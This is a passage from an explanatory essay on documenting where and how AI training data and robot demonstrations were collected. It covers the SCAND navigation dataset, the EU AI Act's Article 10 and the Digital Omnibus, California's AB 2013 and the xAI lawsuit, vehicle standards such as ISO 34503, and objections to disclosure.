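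| Instructions | Operators walked behind the robot and did not explicitly interact with the crowd | Any guidance on passing, yielding or speed |
| Local norms | Possible habits of staying right and overtaking on the left | How often operators did either, and whether they meant to |
| Encounters | Twelve kinds of tag, such as overtaking (14 drives) and passing people in conversation (38) | Number of head-on encounters, side each person took |
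| Exclusions | Nothing | Discarded drives and the reasons |

Karnan and colleagues thoroughly document what a general datasheet covers, such as funding and ethics approval. Most of what they leave out is about how the operators behaved.

The most important missing record is what the operators were told to do. A photo caption in the paper describes "sticking to the right of the road" as a socially compliant strategy, so the researchers evidently regarded it as good manners, but a reader can't tell whether they asked the operators to do it. If they did, operators may have stayed right when they would otherwise have dodged left around someone, and the recordings would show more keeping right than is normal for them. If they didn't, the recordings are better evidence of how the four operators respond to other people.

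The number of drives each of the four operators recorded affects how much personal style the dataset contains, since the effective number of demonstrators could be anywhere from just over one to four. The recording dates may also matter, because the journal received the paper in February 2022 and some recordings could come from the pandemic, when people may have kept more distance than they do now.

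An auditor could recover some of this from the recordings. The tags apply to whole drives, so a drive with one oncoming pedestrian gets the same tag as a drive with thirty, but the auditor could watch all 8.7 hours in little more than a working day and count the encounters. The auditor can't recover the instructions or the discarded drives that way, so the team has to document them at the time, as the ACME team did when it reported the three stock phrases its operators used and their reasons for pressing "Discard".

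For a builder in Singapore, the most useful entry is the paper's one-sentence warning about keeping to the right. The paper included this warning without using a form, but a form would help authors who consider their own habits too ordinary to mention.

### Local setting in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts the strictest data requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring or grading students, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. Article 10(4) requires their datasets to take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of intended use (European Commission, *Article 10*).

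Article 10(4) comes closer to covering local norms than the Act's other data rules because it includes the word "behavioural". Suppose a system that grades essays in Finnish schools was trained on American essays with American teachers' marks. It might reward a personal opening that a Finnish teacher would mark down. Article 10(4) would require the developer to consider that difference, but only "to the extent required by the intended purpose". Taking a setting into account also does not necessarily mean collecting data there.

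Other parts of Article 10 require developers to manage where their data comes from, how they clean it, and what they assume it represents. Developers must also look for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. A robot that keeps to the wrong side of a corridor might still comply if it only inconveniences people.

Developers must document their training data for the authorities. The technical file must describe where the data came from and its scope, in a part that the European Commission's *Annex 4* page calls "datasheets". The file must also explain how the developer selected and cleaned the data, so it should show whether anyone dropped unusual encounters as outliers. The public has no general right to read the file.

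A recital to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, gives providers a reason to record demonstrations in the setting where the system will be used. If a provider trains and tests a high-risk system on data that reflects the intended setting, authorities should presume that the system meets the relevant data requirement. This presumption is generally reasonable, but local data can still teach the wrong rule if the developer filters out the conflict cases.

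None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left Article 10(4) unchanged. The table shows when the main rules on training data apply.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Listed high-risk uses, such as grading | 2 December 2027 |
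| AI Act, Article 10 | High-risk AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent rules for machinery | High-risk AI in machines, including many robots | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, public training summary | General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| California's AB 2013 | Generative AI offered to Californians | 1 January 2026 |

If a developer puts a high-risk system on the market before its compliance date, the duties apply only once the developer significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The standards detailing the duties are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

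### Cars and robots under the Act

The Act lists motor vehicles in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of its articles apply directly to high-risk AI in products listed there. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 10 is not one of them. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain new rules for vehicles. Tesla's European approval therefore depended on vehicle regulations, and Article 10(4) gave nobody a right to ask where the cars' training data had been collected.

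The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, which affects robots. The Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's, including those on data, to the EU's machinery regulation. Until it does, a company that sells delivery robots can't know exactly what it will have to document.

Much will depend on whether a robot's navigation counts as a safety component. The amended definition excludes AI used only for convenience or efficiency but includes AI whose failure would endanger people. A navigation network that sometimes steers a robot into people would presumably qualify. It is less clear that anyone would examine which side the robot passes people on, because blocking a corridor is rarely dangerous.

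### Public summaries for language models

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the Digital Omnibus did not suspend this duty. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce it, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

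The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. According to its *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. Developers list their main datasets and describe their other sources in prose. For text they crawled themselves, they also name the top 10 percent of web domains by amount of content taken.

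That list of domains could show whether a model learned mostly from American news sites or from forums in several countries, but not whose pages the developer kept from each domain. Two companies could publish nearly the same list even if only one of them used C4's blocklist, which removed far more pages in some dialects than in others. The template is mainly meant to help people enforce legal rights such as copyright, and for that purpose the name of a source matters more than how its pages are written.

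California has a similar law, AB 2013. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), developers must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, when they collected the data, and whether and why they cleaned it. The list doesn't include the countries, languages or kinds of people that the text came from. The law concerns generative AI, so it probably doesn't apply to a network that only steers a car or a robot.

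The first disclosures are very general. OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, material from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. Readers can't tell from it whether a filter favoured Wikipedia's style.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, is challenging the law as a violation of its constitutional rights. A federal judge refused on 4 March 2026 to block enforcement against the company while the case continues, and an appeals court heard arguments about that refusal on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. Lawfare explains that the result may depend on how strictly the court applies the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, and that its answer could affect other transparency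 laws.

### Standards for automated vehicles

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives engineers a detailed vocabulary for an automated car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it may drive. It sorts these into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and darkness) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the car's own speed). A developer can use it to state, for example, that a car may drive on city streets in Rotterdam, in daylight and light rain, at up to 50 kilometres an hour.

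A design domain describes where a car may drive, not where it learned its behaviour. If one company trained a planner on recordings from Rotterdam and another trained one on recordings from Phoenix, both could declare the Rotterdam domain above in identical words. Yet the two cars might behave noticeably differently around cyclists at Rotterdam's junctions.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, deals with training data more directly. Under it, developers derive requirements for the dataset from what the car has to do safely, check the data against them, and maintain the data as conditions change. They also show that the data represents the conditions in which the car will operate. The company in Phoenix would have trouble showing this for a city full of cyclists. But the specification is not itself a law, and because it concerns hazards, it gives developers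 no reason to record driving habits that merely irritate people.

United Nations rules focus on how the car behaves. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires an active system to follow the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. The UN's wider regulation on automated driving systems takes a similar approach and also expects manufacturers to present a documented argument that the system is safe.

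This works well for written rules, but a regulator can test for customs in the same way only if it knows which ones to look for. The places where the car's training data was collected would provide a starting list. If a manufacturer declared those places in the vocabulary of ISO 34503, a regulator could compare them with the design domain line by line. Any condition that appears only in the design domain would be a candidate for extra testing.

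### Objections to fuller disclosure

Companies object most strongly that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. In a court filing quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI said that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap". It has since argued that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California replied that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

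California's reply works for facts that would rarely help a competitor much, such as the country where a team recorded its demonstrations. It works less well for filters. The DataComp-LM experiments showed that the choice of filter strongly affects how much computation a language model needs, so a company has good commercial reasons to hide its filter. The filter also helps determine whose writing the model imitates. A possible compromise, as in the AI Act's arrangement for high-risk systems, is to give authorities the details and the public a summary. This relies on the authorities having the time and expertise to ask about norms.

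Privacy is a more serious problem for small datasets than for large ones. SCAND had only four operators, so a record of each one's age, gender and native language would identify them to anyone who knew the laboratory. A classifier could partly tell two of them apart by their driving, so someone might also link those traits to particular recordings. The team could instead publish a summary, such as how many of the four learned to drive in the United States, and share the individual records only with auditors.

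The EU's Digital Omnibus makes some sensitive data easier to use. Developers and deployers can process data on traits such as ethnicity or health when they strictly need it to detect and correct certain biases, but they must restrict access and delete the data afterwards. An auditor could use this exception to check whether a robot mispredicts people with disabilities, provided that no other data would work.

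The objection with the most evidence is that documentation takes too many resources. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* presents full datasheets for three popular datasets, concludes that the approach would not scale with limited resources, and proposes a shorter format. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus mostly postponed its requirements. The amended Act does let small and medium-sized companies submit their technical documentation on a simplified form.

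A record of the demonstration environment can be short, however. The one for SCAND has eight lines, and the researchers could have filled most of its gaps in an afternoon while they still remembered the answers. Web text is harder to document because no curator can interview millions of authors, but classifiers can estimate its mix of languages, countries and subjects.

Sceptics also doubt that anyone reads these records. Yang's figures show that popular datasets have fuller cards, but not whether users opened them. Supporters of disclosure have particular readers in mind. Nonprofit groups backing California's law argue in Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that companies using AI hiring tools need such facts to judge their own legal risk. AI researchers told the appeals court that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data, according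 to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

Those readers need more specific answers than OpenAI's broad categories provide. A hospital buying a corridor robot could ask the seller which side people walked on where the operators recorded the demonstrations, how many people walked on the other side, and what the company deleted before training. The hospital has little use for fifty answers about funding and file formats. It could also make the seller's answers to its questions part of the contract.
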